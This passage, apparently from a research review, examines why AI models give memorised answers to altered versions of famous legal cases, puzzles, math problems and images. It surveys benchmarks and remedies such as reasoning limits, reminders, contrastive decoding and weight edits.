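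Questions about older events are more revealing. Suppose that on March 3, 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful at the time but became lawful on August 24, 2017, when the law changed. A model that knows both versions still has to use the date in the prompt to choose between them. Prior and colleagues report that the strongest models they tested on such questions, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2, often failed to set aside the more recent law. Web search helped inconsistently and tended to favor newer law even when the older version applied.

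This is close to exemplar substitution, with the current rule as the exemplar. But the current rule isn't necessarily the one that appears most often in the training data, and the researchers chose provisions at random partly to avoid textbook examples.

The opposite error also occurs. *CLaw* (2025) found that o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cited Chinese provisions that had been repealed or were invented. Only the repealed provisions could be memorized answers that are no longer correct.

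A model can also fail to adapt for reasons unrelated to memory. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues) tested how models respond to 31 kinds of revision to a law. The models were reliable when the outcome should have stayed the same but struggled when it should have changed. They also did better when the wording made a revision explicit than when it only implied one, which suggests they were partly matching keywords.

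Few legal benchmarks check whether a model uses outdated law. *NitiBench+* (2026) examined 53 and found none that grades a model on which version of a statute it used.

### Overruled precedents

Courts also change the law by overruling their own precedents. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of asking a model whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, after lawyers had written about it as current law for three decades. A model that answers "yes" would be giving what used to be the standard answer. The paper notes that audits of AI legal research tools have documented similar failures, but it does not measure how often models get this question wrong.

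Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, ran a larger test with 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full text of the later opinion, which states what it overrules, and asked three questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two best models:

| Model | Which cases did this overrule? | Did it overrule the earlier case? | Did the earlier case overrule it? |
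|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |

Gemini scored low on the second question mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. It wrongly answered "no" only five times, compared with 55 times for GPT-5. On the first question, GPT-5 answered correctly for 82% of the opinions from 1954 onward but only 35% of the 17 opinions from before 1882.

This test measures reading more than memory. Some wrong answers to the first question named another case that the opinion mentions. If those cases were usually more famous than the ones the court had overruled, that would suggest substitution, but the study did not compare how famous they were.

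### Changing one decisive fact

The closest thing to a test with altered precedents uses ordinary criminal cases. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs from Chinese cases covering 261 criminal charges. Both versions in a pair have the same charge and nearly the same facts, but the altered version changes one condition so that the facts no longer establish the charge. The researchers edited the cases with help from language models, and criminal-law annotators inspected a sample.

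Qwen3-8B accepted the charge in both versions for about 54% of the 1,150 test pairs, and GLM-4-9B did so for about 45%. The paper doesn't report these shares, but they follow from its other percentages, which fit groups of 617 and 518 pairs. Each model's trap rate must be at least this high, because it excludes any pairs where the model got the original wrong.

A model that tends to find everyone guilty would get the same result without remembering any case, and these models do seem to have that tendency. When Wang and colleagues removed the decisive facts from a separate set of cases, or left only the accusation, Qwen still accepted the charge 63% of the time and GLM 84%. The cases also aren't famous, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them individually.

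The edits may also leave traces that models can detect. After further training on such pairs, both models judged about 99% of the test cases correctly. But on the cases with missing evidence, they accepted the charge at least 94% of the time. They had apparently learned to recognize the edited cases instead of checking whether the facts supported the charge.

Models can respond to a decisive fact when the prompt states the rule and no famous case competes with it. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested this outside law, on decisions in finance, healthcare and education. In one case, a bank requires a credit score of 680, and the researchers raised the applicant's score from 672 to 700. Models passed 82% of such checks.

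Similar cases in the prompt can push a model away from the answer they support. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested a model by showing it near-copies of the case it had to decide. The near-copies were edited to qualify for approval but had no recorded outcome. Approval of the original case fell by 22 percentage points. One explanation in the paper is that the model counts what the case lacks compared with the near-copies against it, whether or not the rules make that difference decisive. In legal terms, the model would be distinguishing the case from the near-copies on a difference that may not matter.

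A direct test would therefore need both decisive and harmless changes to landmark cases. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) makes both kinds of change to Chinese cases to test whether a model changes the statute it applies only when it should. To reverse holdings, researchers could use the method in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which rewrites real holdings so that they misstate the law, although that paper tests whether software detects the misstatement. With *Miranda*, researchers could state in the prompt that a fictional country's highest court had decided the case the other way, then ask what a lower court there must do.

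## Do larger models, longer reasoning or other methods reduce the error?

Newer models usually make this error less often than older ones. It is hard to say why, because developers change their models' size, training data and reasoning all at once. The most useful tests change only one of these.

### Size

Studies disagree on whether larger models make this error less often. In tests by Vo and colleagues, the larger Qwen2.5-VL gave the canonical answer to altered pictures more often than the smaller one, but in CounterCount larger models usually did better. Common facts overshadowed rare ones somewhat more in larger models, and size made no clear difference in MedEinst, a medical test.

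A larger model tends to read its input more accurately, but it has also memorized the famous case more firmly, and on an altered case these two changes work against each other. As a rough sketch, suppose that

log odds of the canonical answer = pull of memory − pull of the changed detail

A larger model can be more or less likely to make the error, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a small model, the pull toward the canonical answer is 2 and the pull of the changed detail is 1, so the log odds are 1 and the canonical answer is 73% likely. If a larger model doubles both pulls, the log odds rise to 2 and the canonical answer becomes 88% likely, even though the changed detail has twice the pull it had before. If the pulls instead grow to 3 and 4, the likelihood falls to 27%.

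As models get larger, their memory of proverbs seems to grow faster than their ability to follow a request to change them. The public test MemoTrap asks models for a familiar saying with a new ending, such as a version of "Actions speak louder than words" that ends in "thoughts". Zhang and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on overshadowing that larger models were more likely to write the usual ending.

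Two models of the same size can also differ enormously. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *BaseRSI*, tested recent vision-language models on 128 questions from the altered pictures that Vo and colleagues published. Qwen3.6-27B got 42% right and Qwen3.8-27B got 75%, although both have 27 billion parameters. The slightly larger Gemma-4-31B got 46%. The newer Qwen model may be better at looking, or it may have trained on the pictures, which are public. (The models of 2025 averaged 17% on the full set, but these 128 questions may be an easier selection.)

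The model o3 solved twice as many of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' altered puzzles as GPT-4o. They call the improvement in newer models' reasoning on such puzzles marginal, which seems too harsh.

### Thinking for longer

Writing out its reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice a change and to return to the familiar case. Jang and colleagues tested this with 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 questions based on ten classic puzzles. One of the puzzles is Fibonacci's, about a pair of rabbits whose offspring keep breeding. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is always just one pair. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, took "permanently" to mean "temporarily" and calculated the usual Fibonacci numbers.

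Four of the models can run with thinking on or off, which makes for a clean comparison. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Altered AIME, thinking off | Altered AIME, thinking on | Altered puzzles, thinking off | Altered puzzles, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
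| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 52.8 |

Thinking helped none of the models. It hurt both Qwen models badly and made almost no difference to Gemini on the puzzles. On the AIME problems, the drops for Gemini and Claude are within the margin of error. Larger size didn't reduce the harm to Qwen, since thinking lowered the 235-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME problems more than the smaller model's.

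With thinking enabled, Qwen3-32B recognized the changed condition in 96% of its puzzle solutions, up from 84%, but solved far fewer puzzles. That is hard to explain unless the model interpreted the condition correctly and then did not apply it. On the AIME problems, recognition fell from 91% to 77%, so the model also seems to have missed the change more often there.

Jang and colleagues describe three ways models fail to apply a condition they were given. Some try one interpretation after another instead of accepting the plain one. Some assume a typing or translation error. Others follow only part of the instructions, typically the last or most prominent part.

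Ten puzzles are a narrow basis for general conclusions, and some of the mathematics answers may be disputable. OpenAI's o4-mini helped check the altered mathematics problems but solved only 19% of the AIME ones itself. Someone with mathematical expertise also reviewed each problem, which makes bad questions less likely.

### A paradox with nothing to solve

The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that sound like famous paradoxes but ask for something trivial. One describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are (the answer is one).

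The set has 812 questions, of which 92 are plain and 720 have one to seven distracting pieces of mathematics added. The researchers varied reasoning length by telling models how much to think. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they thought longer. They typically began by naming the paradox, then applied its elaborate solution.

Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize, so the model answered the simple question instead. This explanation fits the results of Malek and colleagues, who found that models did better when a famous puzzle had a new story.

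Accuracy can also fall as reasoning gets longer on questions that don't use the wording of a famous paradox. In another task, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics as a distractor and asks how many fruits there are. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. Gema and colleagues also let R1 choose its own reasoning length, sampled five replies per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five distractors, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest replies to 30% for the longest. That ranking can't show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. The experiments that requested a particular length are better evidence, and in those R1's accuracy didn't show the same fall.

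The researchers also tried tasks where earlier work had found that larger models do worse. Longer reasoning did little harm on those tasks, so the effects of model size and reasoning length probably have different causes.

A model may derive the correct answer to a changed problem and still give the answer to the original. *ReverseMath* (2026) changes mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and counts how often models still give the original answer. In one example, the model correctly reached 100 − 101 = −1. It then rejected this result because a number of feet cannot be negative, wrote "100-|-1|=20" (the correct value is 99), and answered 20, the answer to the original problem. Models gave the original answer less often on newer benchmarks such as AIME 2025 than on older ones such as MATH-500. This is consistent with models having memorized the older answers, although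 the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

### What do the models of 2026 do?

Jang, Gema and their colleagues tested no models from 2026, and newer evidence on reasoning is mixed. Strong models at their highest settings avoided most of the traps in the medical test mARC-QA, but thinking raised accuracy on CounterCount's altered pictures by only about four points. Qwen3.8-27B already reasons before it answers, and telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy on the altered pictures only from 74.7% to 75.3%. Taking the most common of five answers left its accuracy unchanged at 74.7%.

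The error persists in some recent models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues showed a picture of a large flightless bird with three legs to Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, at seven combinations of model and reasoning effort. All 21 replies said it had two legs. When shown a five-legged wolf, Terra answered "five" all three times and the other models always answered "four". The researchers picked these pictures because Qwen3.8-27B usually got them wrong, so the replies don't show how common the error is.

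### Less thinking, or a reminder

If long reasoning leads a model back to the old problem, cutting it short might help. Jang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-32B by inserting a sentence, once the model had used a set number of tokens, that made it answer immediately. They also tried three reminders that the problem had no typing errors and that the model must follow it as written. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for the strictest limit and the most effective reminder:

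| Setting | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thinking | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| At most 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Best reminder | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |

The limit helped on the altered problems but made the model much worse at the original AIME problems, which are hard and need long solutions. Looser limits helped less on the altered problems and did less harm on the originals.

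Jang and colleagues found that the best reminder raised scores by 13 points on altered AIME problems and 10 on altered MATH500 problems, without lowering scores on the original problems. They stress that models remained rigid despite the reminders, but these gains are more encouraging than that suggests. Some of the improvement may be luck, since this was the best of three reminders and each score has a margin of error of roughly four to eight points. The weakest reminder gained only one point on the altered MATH500 problems. Reminders are still easy to try, because they add only a sentence to the prompt.

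### Subtracting the familiar answer

A more direct remedy addresses the way famous facts overshadow rare ones. If a model ignores a word in the prompt, removing that word should hardly change its answer. Zhang and colleagues use this to detect and correct the problem with a method called CoDA, a form of *contrastive decoding*, which chooses each word of the output by comparing two sets of probabilities.

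Their example is the question "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning area?", to which a Qwen model answered "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian. The method has four steps:

1. Mask a word that might be overshadowed, here "African", to get a second prompt.
2. Run the model on both prompts and compare the probabilities of each possible next token.
3. If they are nearly the same, conclude that the masked word had too little influence.
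4. Choose the next token by how much more probable the full prompt makes it.

In symbols, X is the full prompt, X′ is the masked one, and the score of a token y is

score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

The second term is the model's prior without the rare condition, so subtracting it removes the advantage of an answer that was likely anyway. The method considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers and each name treated as one token, that the model gives these probabilities:

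| Candidate | Full prompt | "African" masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| An African researcher | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| An irrelevant word | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 3.69 |

Ordinary decoding favors Bengio. After the subtraction, the African researcher beats Bengio easily. The irrelevant word would have the highest score of all, but the cutoff is 1% of 0.50, or 0.005, which excludes it. (Tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt get a slightly different correction, so that they don't win automatically.)

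These are the 2025 paper's results for Llama-2-7B-chat, as percentages of exactly correct answers. NQ-Swap contains passages that contradict a fact the model has memorized.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Step-by-step reasoning | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a new ending (MemoTrap) | 28.8 | 30.1 | 41.9 |
| Passages that contradict memory (NQ-Swap) | 8.5 | 19.2 | 26.8 |
| Overshadowed dates of events | 41.4 | 40.4 | 65.0 |

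Mistral-7B gained 11, 15 and 22 points on the same tests. These are large improvements for a method that needs no training, although the model still got nearly three quarters of the NQ-Swap questions wrong.

The earlier version, from the 2024 paper, used a similar subtraction but removed the word instead of masking it. It cut error rates by 11% to 39% of their original value. The smallest cut was for Llama-2-13B on questions about celebrities, where the error rate fell from 86% to 76%. Repeating the ignored condition in the prompt did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse.

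The method helps less as the familiar answer becomes more dominant. On random tokens, it cut Llama-2-7B's error rate by 32% when popular statements outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1, but by only 14% at 100 to 1. The method may therefore do little for altered versions of famous riddles.

Detection is also difficult. The 2024 paper reports F1 scores from 42% to 84%, depending on the model and the task. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors that the method catches. Finding the ignored word can require an extra run of the model for each word that might be the cause. An altered puzzle may also differ from the original by a missing condition, which leaves no word to mask.

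False alarms matter because the subtraction can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose someone asks for the beautiful capital of Poland, and the method masks "beautiful". If Warsaw's probability is 0.95 with the word and 0.96 without it, its score is −0.01. If Kraków's is 0.02 with the word and 0.015 without it, its score is 0.29, so the method answers "Kraków". The word "beautiful" had little influence, as it should, but the probabilities alone don't show whether a word should have had more.

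### Building the advice into the model

Vo and colleagues found that telling a model to report only what is visible helped very little. Zhang, Dong and colleagues reduced the error much more with a detailed counting procedure and a finer view of the picture. They then built both into the model so that users do not have to ask for them.

The researchers had Qwen3.8-27B study its own wrong answers and propose changes to the way it received questions. It made 269 proposals, and the researchers chose which to accept using a statistical test on separate questions. The counting procedure includes an instruction to trust direct observation over the typical number. To build this procedure into the model's weights, the researchers ran the model on the same replies with and without the procedure in the prompt, and recorded how the activations changed at each of the 64 layers. They then fitted a linear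 function to predict this change and wrote it into 65 little-used neurons per layer, about 0.23% of the weights. To give the model a finer view of the image, they changed the part that divides the image into squares so that it uses smaller ones.

Here are the results on the altered pictures, averaged over three runs:

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.7 |
| Finer view built in | 78.4 |
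| Counting procedure built in | 81.0 |
| Both supplied with each question | 87.0 |
| Both built in | 91.1 |

The finer view and the counting procedure correct different faults. When a car's Audi logo had five rings instead of four, the unchanged model answered "four" in all ten runs. The finer view raised the number of image tokens covering the logo from 21 to 84, but the model still answered "four" every time. Adding the counting procedure produced the right answer in six of seven runs. For the five-legged wolf, the finer view alone corrected the answer in all five runs, while the procedure alone never did. This suggests that the model failed to use what it saw on the car but couldn't see the wolf's legs clearly enough to count them.

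The researchers also varied the strength of the counting edit on the Audi picture. The model was right in none of 16 runs at half strength, one at full strength, all 16 at 1.8 times full strength and 13 at double strength. At the higher strengths, its reasoning often referred to an "instruction" to trust direct observation, although the prompt contained none. These results are good evidence that the edit changed the answer, at least on that picture.

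Average accuracy on the five benchmarks that supplied the practice questions rose from 60.4% to 72.1%. On five others, which cover charts, spatial puzzles and similar tasks, it rose from 64.5% to 70.7%. The closest of these to this subject is HallusionBench, which tests visual illusions and errors that come from language. The model's score on it rose from 74.2% to 81.3%, but the finer view alone raised it to 79.7%. The remaining 1.6 points are within the variation between runs, so it isn't clear that the advice to trust observation helps with other kinds of altered picture.

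The finer view requires more computation for every picture. The wolf took up 84 image tokens before the change and 2,124 afterwards. Of the 1,280 test questions, 38 went from always wrong to always right after the change, and six went from always right to always wrong. In the one failed run on the Audi logo, the edited model counted six rings.

None of these scores separately measures accuracy on ordinary pictures of familiar things. A model that has learned to rely less on the usual number might report five rings on a normal Audi logo, which has four, and an average over mixed questions could hide that error.

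### Training on altered cases

Training models on altered cases is the most obvious remedy, but so far it has helped little. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tried two standard kinds of further training on practice questions that included altered pictures. Training the model on example answers raised its accuracy on new altered pictures from 74.7% to 76.3%, and rewarding correct answers raised it to 76.8%. The average on the five other benchmarks hardly changed. This is a weak test of what training could do, because the practice set had only 640 questions, and only a fifth of them came from the altered pictures. Putting four worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy to 68.0%.

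Training can also teach models the wrong thing. Wang, Tian and colleagues trained models on altered criminal cases, but the models apparently learned to recognize the editing. Practice hardly helped the medical system ECR-Agent with altered versions of cases it had solved.

Small transformers trained by Chan and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because they learned to follow rules in the prompt when only the rule gave the right answer in training. This suggests that the training set should include the original riddle, several alterations with different answers, and harmless changes that leave the answer alone, so that a model can't rely on memory. With only one alteration per riddle, a model can memorize a second answer. To check whether the skill carries over, researchers would have to hold back whole kinds of change from training. They might train on altered numbers and test on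 missing conditions, or train on extra legs and test on changed flags.

### What weaker memory costs

The familiar answer is right for most of the questions people ask. A method that weakens memory therefore has to gain enough on altered cases to pay for its mistakes on ordinary ones. If it gains g points on altered cases and loses l points on ordinary ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of altered cases is greater than

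l ÷ (g + l)

The table applies this to the 2,000-token limit that Jang and colleagues tested and to two methods from earlier sections: the notice that Yan and colleagues added to their problems and the training that Tam and colleagues gave a small model.

| Method | Gain on altered (points) | Loss on ordinary (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit, AIME | 21.9 | 44.1 | 67% |
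| Token limit, MATH500 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 61% |
| Notice that the wording is correct, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 11 | 38 | 78% |
| Training on "none of the above", Llama 3 8B | 29 | 9 | 24% |

Nobody knows what share of real questions are altered versions of famous ones, but it is surely far below any of these figures. If the share were 1%, a method that gained 20 points on altered cases would lower overall accuracy if it lost more than about 0.2 points on the rest. This calculation counts every mistake equally, which would be wrong in fields like medicine, where some errors are far more dangerous than others.

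A method has fewer drawbacks if it acts only where it is needed. The counting edit in *BaseRSI* mainly affects counting questions. The model's reasoning mentioned the edit's procedure in 32% of replies to those questions and in 0.5% of other replies. But most counting questions are about ordinary things, where the edit isn't needed. To apply it more selectively, the model would have to recognize when a particular dog or logo is unusual, and a model that could do so reliably would already avoid much of the error.
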